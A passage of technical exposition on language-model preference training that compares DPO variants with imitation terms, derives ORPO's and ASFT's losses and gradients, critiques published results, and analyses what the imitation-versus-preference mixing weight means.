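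UltraChat may be an easy case because OpenAI's ChatGPT wrote its responses, so their quality probably varies less than if many people had written them. The benefit of adding demonstrations may also be overstated, because the methods received different amounts of training. One pass over 611 comparisons in batches of 64 takes about ten updates, while using all the UltraChat responses takes more than 300.

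One example suggests that the model learns format and level of detail from this text. Asked how to sew a button on a shirt, a model trained only on preference feedback gave two vague sentences. The SSPO model listed supplies and numbered the steps, much like an UltraChat response to a similar request. Lee and colleagues describe such responses as containing latent preferences. More simply, they have a format and level of detail that people, or at least automatic judges, tend to like. Terse demonstrations, even correct ones, would push the model toward less detailed answers.

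### The published versions compared

The table lists the main losses. "Summed" means the published formula adds the log-probabilities of all the tokens, and "averaged" means it divides this sum by the number of tokens.

| Method | Preference term | Imitated text | Imitation loss | Published weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | Hinge loss on log-probabilities | Human reference or the model's best-ranked sample | Summed | $\lambda$ on imitation, value not given |
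| CPO | DPO without a reference policy | Best-scored of the human, GPT-4 and ALMA translations | Summed | 1 on imitation |
| DPO-Positive | DPO | Chosen response, only while it is below its original probability | Summed | 50 on a penalty inside the preference loss |
| Llama 3 | DPO | Chosen response, sometimes edited by an annotator | Not specified | 0.2 on imitation |
| Iterative reasoning preference optimization | DPO | The model's own correct solutions | Averaged | 1 on preference |
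| MPO (InternVL) | DPO and a quality loss | Chosen response, usually the model's own | Averaged | 1 on imitation, 0.8 on DPO, 0.2 on quality |
| DPO with separate demonstrations | DPO | UltraChat responses | Summed | 1 on imitation |

RPO, from the previous section, and ORPO also imitate the chosen response.

The weights in the last column are not directly comparable, partly because the imitation loss can be summed or averaged over tokens. In CPO, when the chosen and rejected translations are equally likely, the preference term multiplies the gradient of the chosen translation's log-probability by 0.05. The summed imitation loss multiplies it by 1, which is 20 times as much. If the code instead averages the imitation loss over a 40-token translation, that coefficient drops to 0.025, half the preference term's.

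The difference is larger for long chat responses. In the RainbowPO experiment, $\beta$ was 10, so for a 400-token response the preference term starts with a coefficient of 0.0125. A weight of 0.1 on a summed imitation loss is eight times as strong, while the same weight on an averaged loss is 2% as strong. The paper's formula uses the sum. If the code did too, imitation dominated the early updates, which would help explain the lower scores.

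### Versions still in use

Losses that add imitation to DPO remained in use through 2025. Training for the InternVL3.5 models, from August 2025, used MPO as a first stage before reinforcement learning on fresh samples. In October, Wang and colleagues used a loss that adds imitation to DPO for reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B.

Outside translation, *InPars+* (2025), a paper on synthetic training data for search systems, presents CPO as a way around two limits of supervised fine-tuning: the quality of the human references and the model's inability to reject errors in them. That argument applies best to tasks where an automatic score can reliably identify a text better than the reference.

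Training libraries also make these losses easy to try. TRL, an open-source library from Hugging Face, already included most of the DPO variants that Zhao and colleagues tested in 2024, and it added support for MPO's weighted sum in 2025. Preference training doesn't always include the imitation term, though. RainbowPO's final recipe omits it and keeps length normalization, a modified reference policy and a factor that weights each pair by the uncertainty of the model's predictions.

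## Odds-ratio preference optimization

Odds-ratio preference optimization (ORPO) usually starts from a pretrained model that has had no supervised fine-tuning. The model learns to answer requests and to favor chosen responses in the same training run, without a reference policy. Hong, Lee and Thorne proposed the method in *ORPO* (2024) after observing that imitating good responses also makes bad ones more likely.

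### What imitation does to the rejected response

Hong and colleagues trained the language model OPT-350M only on the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of comparisons between assistant replies. The log-probability of the rejected responses rose along with that of the chosen ones, and some rejected responses became more likely than the chosen responses to the same prompts.

The imitation loss has no term for the rejected response, but minimizing it can still make that response more likely. A small step along $g_w$, the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, changes the rejected response's log-probability in proportion to $g_w \cdot g_l$, where $g_l$ is the gradient of the rejected response's log-probability. Two replies to the same question share a topic, a format and many words, so this product is often positive. The same overlap causes likelihood displacement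 in DPO.

A pretrained model gives little probability to any reply in the style of an assistant, so learning that style makes both good and bad replies more likely. The rise is harmless in itself, but imitation alone doesn't reliably separate good replies from bad ones. Hong and colleagues wanted a mild penalty that would, and they took the idea from unlikelihood training, a 2019 method that penalizes a model for giving high probability to unwanted tokens, such as repetitions. Unlikelihood training needs a list of unwanted tokens, whereas ORPO uses the rejected reply in each comparison.

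### Odds and the full loss

ORPO scores a response $y$ of $T$ tokens by its length-normalized likelihood, the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

Write $P_w$ and $P_l$ for this quantity on the chosen and rejected responses. The odds of a response and the odds ratio of the pair are

$$\text{odds}(y) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y \mid x)}, \qquad \text{OR} = \frac{P_w/(1-P_w)}{P_l/(1-P_l)}.$$

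The full loss adds a preference term to the imitation loss on the chosen response, averaged over its tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log P_w + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\log \sigma(\log \text{OR}) = \log\left(1 + \frac{1}{\text{OR}}\right).$$

Here $\lambda$ multiplies the preference term, so a larger value gives more weight to the comparisons. In the general single-stage loss given earlier, $\lambda$ multiplied the imitation term.

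The odds measure the model's typical confidence per token, because $P$ is an average over tokens. Hong and colleagues interpret odds of $k$ as meaning that the model is $k$ times more likely to generate the response than not to, which would be true if $P$ were the probability of the whole response. If a response has 100 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.5, then $P$ is 0.5 and the odds are 1, but the model generates that exact response with a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$.

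Length normalization also keeps the odds ratio distinct from a plain ratio of probabilities. Without it, a long response has a probability so close to 0 that $1 - \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is almost exactly 1, and the two ratios are nearly equal.

### The gradient

Let $G_w$ and $G_l$ be the gradients of $\log P_w$ and $\log P_l$, which are the earlier $g_w$ and $g_l$, each divided by the length of its response. The derivative of $\log \frac{P}{1-P}$ with respect to $P$ is $\frac{1}{P(1-P)}$, and the gradient of $P$ is $P$ times the gradient of $\log P$. The gradient of a response's log-odds is therefore $G/(1-P)$.

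The derivative of $-\log \sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$. With $z = \log \text{OR}$, this gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\delta \left(\frac{G_w}{1-P_w} - \frac{G_l}{1-P_l}\right), \qquad \delta = \frac{1}{1+\text{OR}}.$$

Gradient descent on the full loss then moves the parameters along

$$\left(1 + \frac{\lambda\delta}{1-P_w}\right) G_w - \frac{\lambda\delta}{1-P_l}\, G_l.$$

The published derivation loses the minus sign in front of $\delta$, so its formula for the gradient actually gives the direction of descent.

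The factor $\delta$ is close to 1 when the model strongly favors the rejected response and approaches 0 as the odds ratio grows. The factor $1/(1-P)$ grows with the likelihood $P$, from 1.1 at $P = 0.1$ to 2 at $P = 0.5$ and 10 at $P = 0.9$. Part of the paper's explanation wrongly describes this factor as amplifying the gradient when the likelihood is low.

Suppose that $P_w = 0.5$ and $P_l = 0.4$. The odds are 1 and 0.67, the odds ratio is 1.5 and the preference loss is $\log(1 + 1/1.5) \approx 0.51$. Since $\delta = 0.4$, setting $\lambda = 0.1$ gives a coefficient of $1 + 0.1 \times 0.4/0.5 = 1.08$ on $G_w$ and $-0.1 \times 0.4/0.6 \approx -0.07$ on $G_l$. The update is close to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, because the chosen response's coefficient is only 8% larger than it would be with imitation alone, and the rejected response's coefficient is negative but about one sixteenth the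 size of the chosen response's.

On this pair, a small ORPO step raises the chosen response's likelihood as long as $G_w \cdot G_l$ is less than about 16 times $\|G_w\|^2$. For DPO alone, the corresponding limit is 1 (computed with $g_w$ and $g_l$). ORPO's limit falls to 4.2 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 2.7 at $\lambda = 1$, so a large weight on the preference term can bring back likelihood displacement.

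### Odds or a plain ratio

A simpler preference term would use the ratio $P_w/P_l$, as DPO would with length normalization and no reference policy. Hong and colleagues argue that this ratio suppresses rejected text too strongly for a model that is still learning to answer requests. If $P_w$ is 0.5 and training raises the logarithm of either ratio to 2, $P_l$ has to fall to 0.07 with the plain ratio but only to 0.12 with the odds ratio.

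"ORPO: Monolithic Preference Optimization without Reference Model" also reports training a model on UltraFeedback with the plain probability ratio and with the odds ratio, using the same hyperparameters. With the probability ratio, the average log-likelihood of the rejected responses quickly fell below −4, which corresponds to a $P$ of less than 0.02. With the odds ratio, this happened only after the model had begun to overfit.

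The advantage depends on the responses being fairly likely. When both values of $P$ are small, $1-P$ is close to 1 and the two ratios are nearly equal. For example, likelihoods of 0.05 and 0.04 give a plain ratio of 1.25 and an odds ratio of 1.26. The experiment also kept the hyperparameters fixed, so a smaller weight on the plain ratio might have had an equally mild effect. It tracked likelihoods rather than the quality of the model's answers.

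In *RainbowPO*, Zhao and colleagues show how closely the two are related. If the chosen response is at least as likely per token as the rejected one, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} \leq -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\log P_w - \log P_l}{1 - P_l}\right).$$

The right-hand side is length-normalized DPO without a reference policy, with $1/(1-P_l)$ in place of $\beta$. In the example above, it equals 0.52, and the true value is 0.51. ORPO therefore behaves roughly like a version of DPO in which $\beta$ varies by pair, is never below 1, and increases with the probability the model assigns to the rejected response.

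### The imitation loss inside the preference term

The loss looks as if it had one term for imitation and one for preference, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Some algebra shows that the separation isn't clean. Since $\sigma(\log \text{OR})$ is the chosen response's odds divided by the sum of both odds, multiplying through by $(1-P_w)(1-P_l)$ gives

$$\sigma(\log \text{OR}) = \frac{P_w(1-P_l)}{D}, \qquad D = P_w(1-P_l) + P_l(1-P_w).$$

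Taking the negative logarithm and adding the imitation term yields

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -(1+\lambda)\log P_w - \lambda \log(1-P_l) + \lambda \log D.$$

The imitation loss has a total coefficient of $1+\lambda$ because the preference term contains a copy of it. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) derives this identity and suggests that the separate imitation term may be redundant.

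The identity alone doesn't establish that, because $D$ also depends on $P_w$ and cancels part of the copy. A plain ratio allows the same rearrangement:

$$-\log \sigma(\log P_w - \log P_l) = -\log P_w + \log(P_w + P_l).$$

The two ratios differ in how much of the copy of the imitation loss remains after the cancellation. With the odds ratio, the preference term's net coefficient on $G_w$ is $P_l/D$, which equals the $\delta/(1-P_w)$ found earlier. In the example it is 0.8, so four fifths of the copy remains. With the plain ratio, the net coefficient is $P_l/(P_w+P_l)$, or 0.44.

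The difference grows as the model learns the chosen response. If $P_w$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while $P_l$ stays at 0.4, the coefficient with the odds ratio falls only from 0.80 to 0.69. ORPO's preference term therefore keeps training the model to imitate the chosen response long after the model ranks the pair correctly. This training nearly stops once the rejected response is unlikely, as when $P_w$ is 0.5 and $P_l$ is 0.04, which gives a coefficient of 0.08.

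Raising $\lambda$ therefore increases both imitation and contrast. In the example, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1 makes the push against the rejected response ten times as strong and increases the pull toward the chosen one from 1.08 to 1.8.

### ASFT, a pointwise relative

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ASFT*, proposed a loss that turns out to be ORPO without the term in $D$. ASFT stands for aligned supervised fine-tuning. Its preference term scores each response separately:

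$$-\log \sigma\left(\log\frac{P_w}{1-P_w}\right) - \log \sigma\left(-\log\frac{P_l}{1-P_l}\right) = -\log P_w - \log(1-P_l).$$

The two sides are equal because applying $\sigma$ to the log-odds gives back $P$. The result is the standard loss for a yes-or-no classifier, with "yes" as the label for the chosen response and "no" for the rejected one. Adding the imitation loss, and writing $\lambda$ for the weight on the preference term, gives

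$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = -(1+\lambda)\log P_w - \lambda\log(1-P_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} + \lambda \log D.$$

$D$ equals the probability that exactly one of two independent events with probabilities $P_w$ and $P_l$ occurs. It can't exceed 1, so ORPO's loss is never larger than ASFT's. Lowering ASFT's loss therefore limits how large ORPO's can be, but the two losses can still favor different policies when a model can't reach zero loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues' inference that minimizing ASFT automatically minimizes ORPO is too strong.

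In ASFT, $\lambda$ is even further from being a pure preference weight, because it also adds to the imitation loss. The penalty on the rejected response has weight $\lambda$, which is always less than imitation's total weight of $1+\lambda$.

ASFT is called pointwise because it never compares the two responses. The table gives each preference term's coefficients on $G_w$ and $G_l$, before multiplication by $\lambda$, for a rejected response with $P_l = 0.4$.

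| $P_w$ | ORPO, chosen | ORPO, rejected | ASFT, chosen | ASFT, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | −1.43 | 1 | −0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | −0.67 | 1 | −0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | −0.11 | 1 | −0.67 |

ORPO penalizes the rejected response heavily when the model assigns it a higher probability than the chosen response, and lightly once the chosen response is much more likely. ASFT penalizes the rejected response equally in both cases.

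Wang and colleagues present this independence as an advantage. They argue that losses based on the Bradley–Terry model lower the rejected response's probability faster than they raise the chosen one's, while ASFT treats the two evenly. Their argument has the same weakness as the one in *3D-Properties*, because it uses derivatives with respect to the probabilities rather than the parameters. One useful difference from DPO is that ASFT nearly stops lowering the probability of rejected text that is already unlikely. Its coefficient on the rejected response is $-P_l/(1-P_l)$, which is about −0.01 when $P_l$ is 0.01, whereas DPO's coefficient depends only on the margin.

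All of this requires length normalization. Without it, the probability of a 100-token response would be so small that the penalty on rejected text would have practically no gradient. Wang and colleagues write the ASFT loss with the plain probability of a response, although Gorbatovski and colleagues class ASFT as length-normalized.

Wang and colleagues tested ASFT on UltraFeedback with $\lambda = 0.1$. They used two benchmarks, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a model's answers to those of an older version of GPT-4 on 500 difficult prompts.

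| Training | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9 | 7.92 |
| DPO | 31.8 | 8.03 |
| IPO | 29.6 | 7.95 |
| ORPO | 28.4 | 8.01 |
| ASFT | 32.5 | 8.05 |

With 500 prompts, the standard error of each Arena-Hard score is about 2 points, so ASFT and DPO are effectively tied, and ASFT's 4-point lead over ORPO is only suggestive. ASFT's answers also shared more words with the reference answers than ORPO's did, but word overlap is a poor measure of whether people prefer an answer. Wang and colleagues report that their model made more errors than others on mathematical reasoning.

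The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The experiment therefore compares ways to continue training such a model. It doesn't test the claim that ASFT can replace a separate SFT stage.

### Varying λ

Hong and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with three values of $\lambda$ and tracked the likelihood of both responses.

| Weight on preference term | Chosen responses | Rejected responses |
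|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | More likely | No decrease; stay close to the chosen ones |
| 0.5 | More likely | Less likely |
| 1.0 | Less likely | Less likely, with a wider margin |

At a weight of 1.0, ORPO showed likelihood displacement despite its imitation term. This fits the single-pair thresholds calculated above, which fall as $\lambda$ rises. The effect also depends on the model and the data. When Hong and colleagues trained OPT-350M on HH-RLHF with the same weight, the likelihood of the rejected responses fell, while that of the chosen responses rose about as much as under imitation alone.

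The ORPO paper also compares MT-Bench scores for Mistral models trained with weights of 0.1 and 1.0 on the odds-ratio loss. The larger weight gave lower scores in extraction, math and reasoning, where answers are usually right or wrong. It gave higher scores in STEM, humanities and roleplay, where many different answers can be good. The paper doesn't report this comparison for 0.5, the only one of the three weights at which the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

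Hong and colleagues suggest that a large weight makes the model adapt too closely to the chosen responses. But those responses became less likely at this weight, which is hard to reconcile with their explanation. Likelihood displacement could also explain the result, because it does more harm when a question has one correct answer than when many wordings are equally good. Both explanations are tentative, because each MT-Bench category has only ten questions and the comparison uses one model at each weight.

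### Results against SFT, PPO and DPO

The most controlled comparisons from 2024 used OPT models of three sizes. Hong and colleagues trained each size with SFT alone, SFT followed by PPO or DPO, and ORPO from the pretrained model. They then compared pairs of answers using a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same preference data. The table gives ORPO's win rate against each alternative.

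| Dataset | Model | Against SFT (%) | Against PPO (%) | Against DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | OPT-125M | 84.0 | 66.1 | 41.7 |
| | OPT-350M | 82.7 | 79.4 | 49.4 |
| | OPT-1.3B | 78.0 | 65.9 | 70.9 |
| UltraFeedback | OPT-125M | 73.2 | 71.4 | 48.8 |
| | OPT-350M | 80.5 | 85.8 | 50.5 |
| | OPT-1.3B | 69.4 | 65.7 | 57.8 |

ORPO beat SFT and PPO at every model size. It lost to or tied with DPO on the smaller models and beat it on the largest. Its results relative to DPO improved with size on both datasets, but three small models are weak evidence of how the methods would compare at larger scales.

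The methods also received different amounts of training. SFT made one pass over the data at a maximum learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$. DPO followed that pass with up to three more at $5 \times 10^{-6}$, with $\beta = 0.1$, while ORPO trained for ten passes at $8 \times 10^{-6}$. For DPO and ORPO, Hong and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss, which for DPO usually came from the first or second pass. ORPO therefore had more opportunity to learn from the chosen responses than SFT or DPO. The SFT baseline may have been especially undertrained, since human ratings of InstructGPT's supervised models kept improving over many passes. Some of ORPO's lead may come from imitating the chosen responses for longer rather than from the odds ratio.

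Another weakness of the PPO comparison is that PPO optimized a reward model with 350 million parameters, while the larger reward model scored the results. PPO could therefore lose by exploiting errors in the smaller model that the larger one didn't share. No people rated the answers in these comparisons.

Hong and colleagues evaluated larger models on AlpacaEval 2.0, here without the correction for length. They set $\lambda$ to 0.25 for Phi-2, 0.2 for Llama 2 and 0.1 for Mistral. Zephyr β is a public model trained from Mistral with SFT followed by DPO.

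| Base model | Training | Win rate (%) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | SFT | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| | ORPO | 6.35 | 0.74 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | Meta's chat version | 4.96 | 0.67 |
| | ORPO | 9.44 | 0.85 |
| Mistral (7B) | Zephyr β | 10.99 | 0.96 |
| | ORPO | 11.33 | 0.97 |
| | ORPO on cleaned data | 12.20 | 0.98 |

The clearest gain is on Phi-2, but a win rate below 1% after SFT and DPO suggests that the baseline had gone badly wrong. Hong and colleagues could not evaluate the corresponding Llama 2 baseline's answers at all. They take this as support for ORPO, but a failed baseline is better evidence of a problem with its own settings than of ORPO's merit. On Mistral, where the comparison is with Zephyr, a working DPO model, the differences are within the margin of error. ORPO still matched Zephyr in one training stage and with UltraFeedback alone,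 while Zephyr's developers also used a separate set of demonstrations.

These results date from 2024. Single-stage ORPO scored well below DPO in later controlled tests by Zhao and colleagues and by Gorbatovski and colleagues.

Like CPO, ORPO saves memory and computation by dropping the reference policy. Each pair needs two forward passes instead of four, but total computation falls by less than half because the backward passes remain. Wang and colleagues found that ASFT, which also drops the reference policy, took 13% less time than DPO and used 16.7% less memory at its peak.

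### Less variety for each prompt

Hong and colleagues also measured how much the models' answers varied. For each of 160 prompts, they sampled five answers, converted them to vectors with Google's Gemini Pro and calculated the average cosine similarity, where a higher value means less variety.

| Model | Training | Same prompt | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | SFT, then DPO | 0.801 | 0.602 |
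| | ORPO | 0.891 | 0.517 |
| Llama 2 | SFT, then DPO | 0.889 | 0.566 |
| | ORPO | 0.901 | 0.509 |

ORPO's answers varied less than DPO's on the same prompt, especially with Phi-2, and more across different prompts. Hong and colleagues conclude that ORPO concentrates probability on the desired tokens and makes answers more specific to the instruction. The concentration may occur because the gradients of both terms in ORPO's loss keep pushing the model toward the chosen response, with no reference policy to limit how far it moves. But the DPO models in this comparison appear to be the same weak baselines as before. A model that gives vague or broken answers can vary widely on one prompt and still sound similar across many, so some of the difference may reflect the quality of the baselines rather than the choice of loss.

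## What the mixing weight means

Published mixing weights range from below 0.001 to 27.8, and they don't all multiply the same term. Even after conversion to a common form, the same weight can produce one model that stays close to its demonstrations and another that is barely influenced by them. An example with only two possible responses is easy to calculate and shows why.

### Two responses and two kinds of evidence

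Suppose a model can answer the post about the beach date in only two ways, with a terse summary (A) or a fuller one (B). The demonstrations show A 80% of the time, but people who compare the two favor A only 30% of the time. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives A, and let $s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ be its log-odds, which serve as the preference score. Averaged over many examples, the two losses are

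$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imit}} = -0.8\log p - 0.2\log(1-p), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -0.3\log\sigma(\beta s) - 0.7\log\sigma(-\beta s).$$

The preference loss is DPO's with a reference policy that gives A and B equal probability. Let $w$ be the share of the weight on the preference term, so that training minimizes $(1-w)\mathcal{L}_{\text{imit}} + w\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$. Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives

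$$(1-w)(p - 0.8) + w\beta\big(\sigma(\beta s) - 0.3\big) = 0.$$

When $\beta = 1$, $\sigma(\beta s)$ is just $p$, and the solution is

$$p = (1-w)\,0.8 + w\,0.3.$$

Equal weights give A a probability of 0.55, halfway between the two sources' values. Each increase of 0.1 in $w$ lowers that probability by 5 percentage points. Here the weight is the share of the answer that comes from the comparisons.

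With $\beta = 0.1$, a more typical value for DPO, this simple relation no longer holds. The table gives the probability of A that minimizes the combined loss.

| Preference share $w$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.0002 |

At equal weights, the comparisons now barely change the model. Lowering the probability of A to 0.55 takes a preference weight about 12 times the imitation weight. Yet training on the comparisons alone would push that probability close to zero. Both effects come from $\beta$. It multiplies the preference gradient, which weakens it, and it shrinks the score inside $\sigma$, so the model's log-odds must be far more extreme before it predicts that only 30% of labelers will favor A.

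A small $\beta$ can make the two losses conflict even when the demonstrations and comparisons agree. If both favored A 80% of the time, every mixing weight would give A a probability of 0.80 at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, equal weights would give 0.83, because the comparisons alone would push the probability close to one.

The nominal weight is the coefficient in the formula. The effective weight is the relative size of the two gradients after each is multiplied by its coefficient. If the model starts at $p = 0.5$ with equal nominal weights, the imitation term pulls the log-odds up with strength 0.3, and the preference term pulls them down with strength $0.2\beta$. The preference pull is 67% as strong as the imitation pull at $\beta = 1$ but only 7% as strong at $\beta = 0.1$. The comparison has to be made at a shared point, such as the first step, because the two weighted gradients cancel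 at the minimum and so have equal size there whatever the nominal weight.

### Tokens, datasets and fading gradients

Whether the code sums or averages the imitation loss over tokens can matter more than $\beta$. For a 200-token response, averaging divides the gradient by 200, so a weight of 1 on the averaged loss equals a weight of 0.005 on the summed loss. Suppose A and B are each 200 tokens long, and the code averages the imitation loss but sums the log-probabilities in the preference term. With equal nominal weights, A then has a probability of 0.30 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.001 at $\beta = 0.1$, compared with 0.55 and 0.78 when the imitation loss is summed.

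Averaging in the preference term has a similar effect on $\beta$. Yuan and colleagues tried values of 0.01 and 0.1 for losses that sum log-probabilities, and 2 and 10 for losses that average them. Averaging also changes the balance between examples, because each token in a 50-token demonstration gets four times the weight of a token in a 200-token one.

Dataset size affects the effective mixing weight when the trainer sums the losses of all examples instead of averaging within each dataset first. With 20,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, the comparisons get a 0.2 share of the weight, which gives A a probability of 0.70 at $\beta = 1$. Collecting another 5,000 comparisons would lower that probability to 0.63, even if the coefficient stayed the same and labelers still favored A 30% of the time. Drawing mixed batches in proportion to dataset size has the same effect.

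The demonstrations can affect the result twice, through the imitation term and through the reference policy. If supervised fine-tuning has already trained the reference policy to give A 80% of the time, DPO measures its score relative to that policy. Equal weights at $\beta = 1$ then give A a probability of 0.71 instead of 0.55.

The balance also shifts during training, even in methods that keep the mixing coefficient fixed, because DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin grows. At $\beta = 0.1$, a pair whose margin has reached 50 has only 1/75 of its initial preference gradient. The imitation coefficient stays the same, so two gradients that began equal end up 75 to 1 in favor of imitation on that pair. At $\beta = 0.01$, the same margin cuts the preference gradient by only about a quarter.

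### Putting γ, λ and ηβ on one scale

To compare published coefficients, one can divide each loss by the coefficient on its preference term. The imitation term then has weight $\lambda$, and the preference share is $w = 1/(1+\lambda)$. The $\gamma$ in PPO-ptx and the $\eta\beta$ in RPO are already imitation weights in this form. ORPO's published $\lambda$ multiplies the preference term instead, so its reciprocal is the imitation weight.

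| Method | Published coefficient | Weight on imitation | Preference share $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-ptx | $\gamma = 27.8$ on pretraining text | 27.8 | 0.03 |
| ORPO (Mistral) | 0.1 on preference | 10 | 0.09 |
| CPO | 1 on imitation | 1 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 | 0.2 on imitation | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| RPO, if $\beta = 0.01$ | $\eta\beta$ on imitation, with $\eta = 0.005$ | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |

Labelers' preferences barely changed with $\gamma$, although the table, taken literally, implies that PPO-ptx is almost entirely imitation. GPT-3 had already been trained on web text for a long time, so the average gradient of the pretraining loss was probably small at the start. ORPO's figure may also mislead, because its preference term itself includes imitation.

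For losses built on DPO, one can go further and compare the pulls on the chosen response at the first step. DPO's coefficient on the gradient of that response's log-probability is then $\beta/2$. The imitation term's pull relative to DPO's is therefore

$$\frac{2\lambda}{\beta} \;\text{ if summed}, \qquad \frac{2\lambda}{\beta T} \;\text{ if averaged over } T \text{ tokens}.$$

For Llama 3, with $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is 4 if Meta summed the imitation loss over tokens and 0.02 if it averaged over 200 tokens. The published recipe omits this detail, so readers can't tell which term dominated at the start of training.

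For RPO, Liu and colleagues derived a weight of $\eta\beta$. With a summed loss, the ratio becomes $2\eta$, so a developer who fixes $\eta$ can change $\beta$ without changing the initial balance. In the two-response example, $\eta = 1$ gives A a probability of 0.55 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.59 at $\beta = 0.1$. Fixing the imitation weight at 1 instead gives 0.55 and 0.78.

### A point on a Pareto front

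The weight can be seen as a choice among the best available compromises between the two losses. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy lowers one loss without raising the other, and the Pareto front is the set of loss pairs that such policies achieve. Any policy that minimizes a weighted sum with two positive weights is Pareto optimal, since a policy that lowered one loss without raising the other would have a lower sum. The weight corresponds to the slope of the front at the chosen point, where a small increase in the imitation loss would reduce the preference loss by $\lambda$ times as much.

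In the two-response example with $\beta = 1$, moving $w$ from 0 to 1 covers the whole front, with $p$ changing at a constant rate. At $\beta = 0.1$, a sweep over $w = 0, 0.1, \dots, 0.9$ would cover only probabilities between 0.80 and 0.61. Most of the front lies between $w = 0.9$ and $w = 1$, so a developer who ran this sweep could wrongly conclude that the weight hardly matters.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, made this kind of interpolation a design requirement. They ask that a loss recover the policy implied by the comparisons at one end of the weight's range and the reference policy at the other, with intermediate policies in between. One of their losses, which they call EXPO, has the form

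$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first term is DPO's loss with $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference, and the second trains the policy to imitate samples from the reference policy. The combined loss has the same form as in the two-response example, with reference samples in place of demonstrations. Hu and colleagues prove that this loss meets their requirement.

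If every pair has some disagreement among labelers, lowering DPO's coefficient $\beta$ toward zero moves its optimum from the reference policy to one that always gives the single most preferred response, rather than to the ideal probabilities. If each prompt has only one labeled pair, as in many public datasets, the optimum doesn't depend on the reference policy. In a test with three responses whose ideal probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, EXPO with a tiny $\lambda$ recovered those probabilities, while DPO put all the probability on the first response.

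A second version of EXPO uses the average as the training target. A squared-error loss trains the model's predicted preference between two responses to match $\lambda$ times the reference policy's prediction plus $1-\lambda$ times the labelers' actual preference. If the reference favors response A 80% of the time and labelers favor it 30% of the time, $\lambda = 0.5$ gives a target of 55%, with no $\beta$ to adjust. Hu and colleagues also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with each version on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, and GPT-4 judged the outputs better than DPO's. This result supports the losses as a whole but doesn't test whether $\lambda$ has its intended meaning in a large network.

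A weighted sum can also miss parts of the front. Suppose training can reach three policies, with these losses above their minimum values:

| Policy | Imitation | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 0 | 1 |
| Compromise | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Preference-follower | 1 | 0 |

The compromise is Pareto optimal because each of the others is worse on one of the losses. But its weighted sum is 0.6 for every $w$, while the imitator's is $w$ and the preference-follower's is $1-w$. One of these is always 0.5 or less, so no weight selects the compromise. Minimizing a weighted sum is equivalent to sliding a straight line toward the origin until it last touches the set of achievable losses. Where the front bulges away from the origin, that last contact is always at a point to one side of the bulge. Raising $w$ past 0.5 therefore makes the result jump from the imitator to the preference-follower.

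This problem would not arise for DPO with imitation if a model could set the score of every response independently. Both losses are convex in those scores, so averaging two policies' scores gives a policy whose loss on each objective is no higher than the average of the two policies' losses. A neural network can't set its scores independently, so its front may have such gaps. When expected reward measures the preference side, a developer can fill a gap by choosing at random between two trained models. The mixture's expected reward is the average of the two models' rewards, and its imitation loss is no worse than the average of theirs, but the developer has to run both models.

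The larger limitation of the Pareto interpretation is that its axes are training losses. A policy can be on the Pareto front for these losses without offering the best compromise between qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy.

### The price of a constraint

A developer may care less about a balance than about a limit, such as not letting the model become too unlikely to produce the demonstrations. The problem is then to minimize $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ subject to $\mathcal{L}_{\text{imit}} \leq c$, and the standard method adds the constraint to the loss with a Lagrange multiplier:

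$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\theta) + \lambda\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{imit}}(\theta) - c\big).$$

The constant $\lambda c$ doesn't affect the gradient, so for a fixed $\lambda$ this is the ordinary single-stage loss. The multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable preference loss falls as the developer relaxes $c$.

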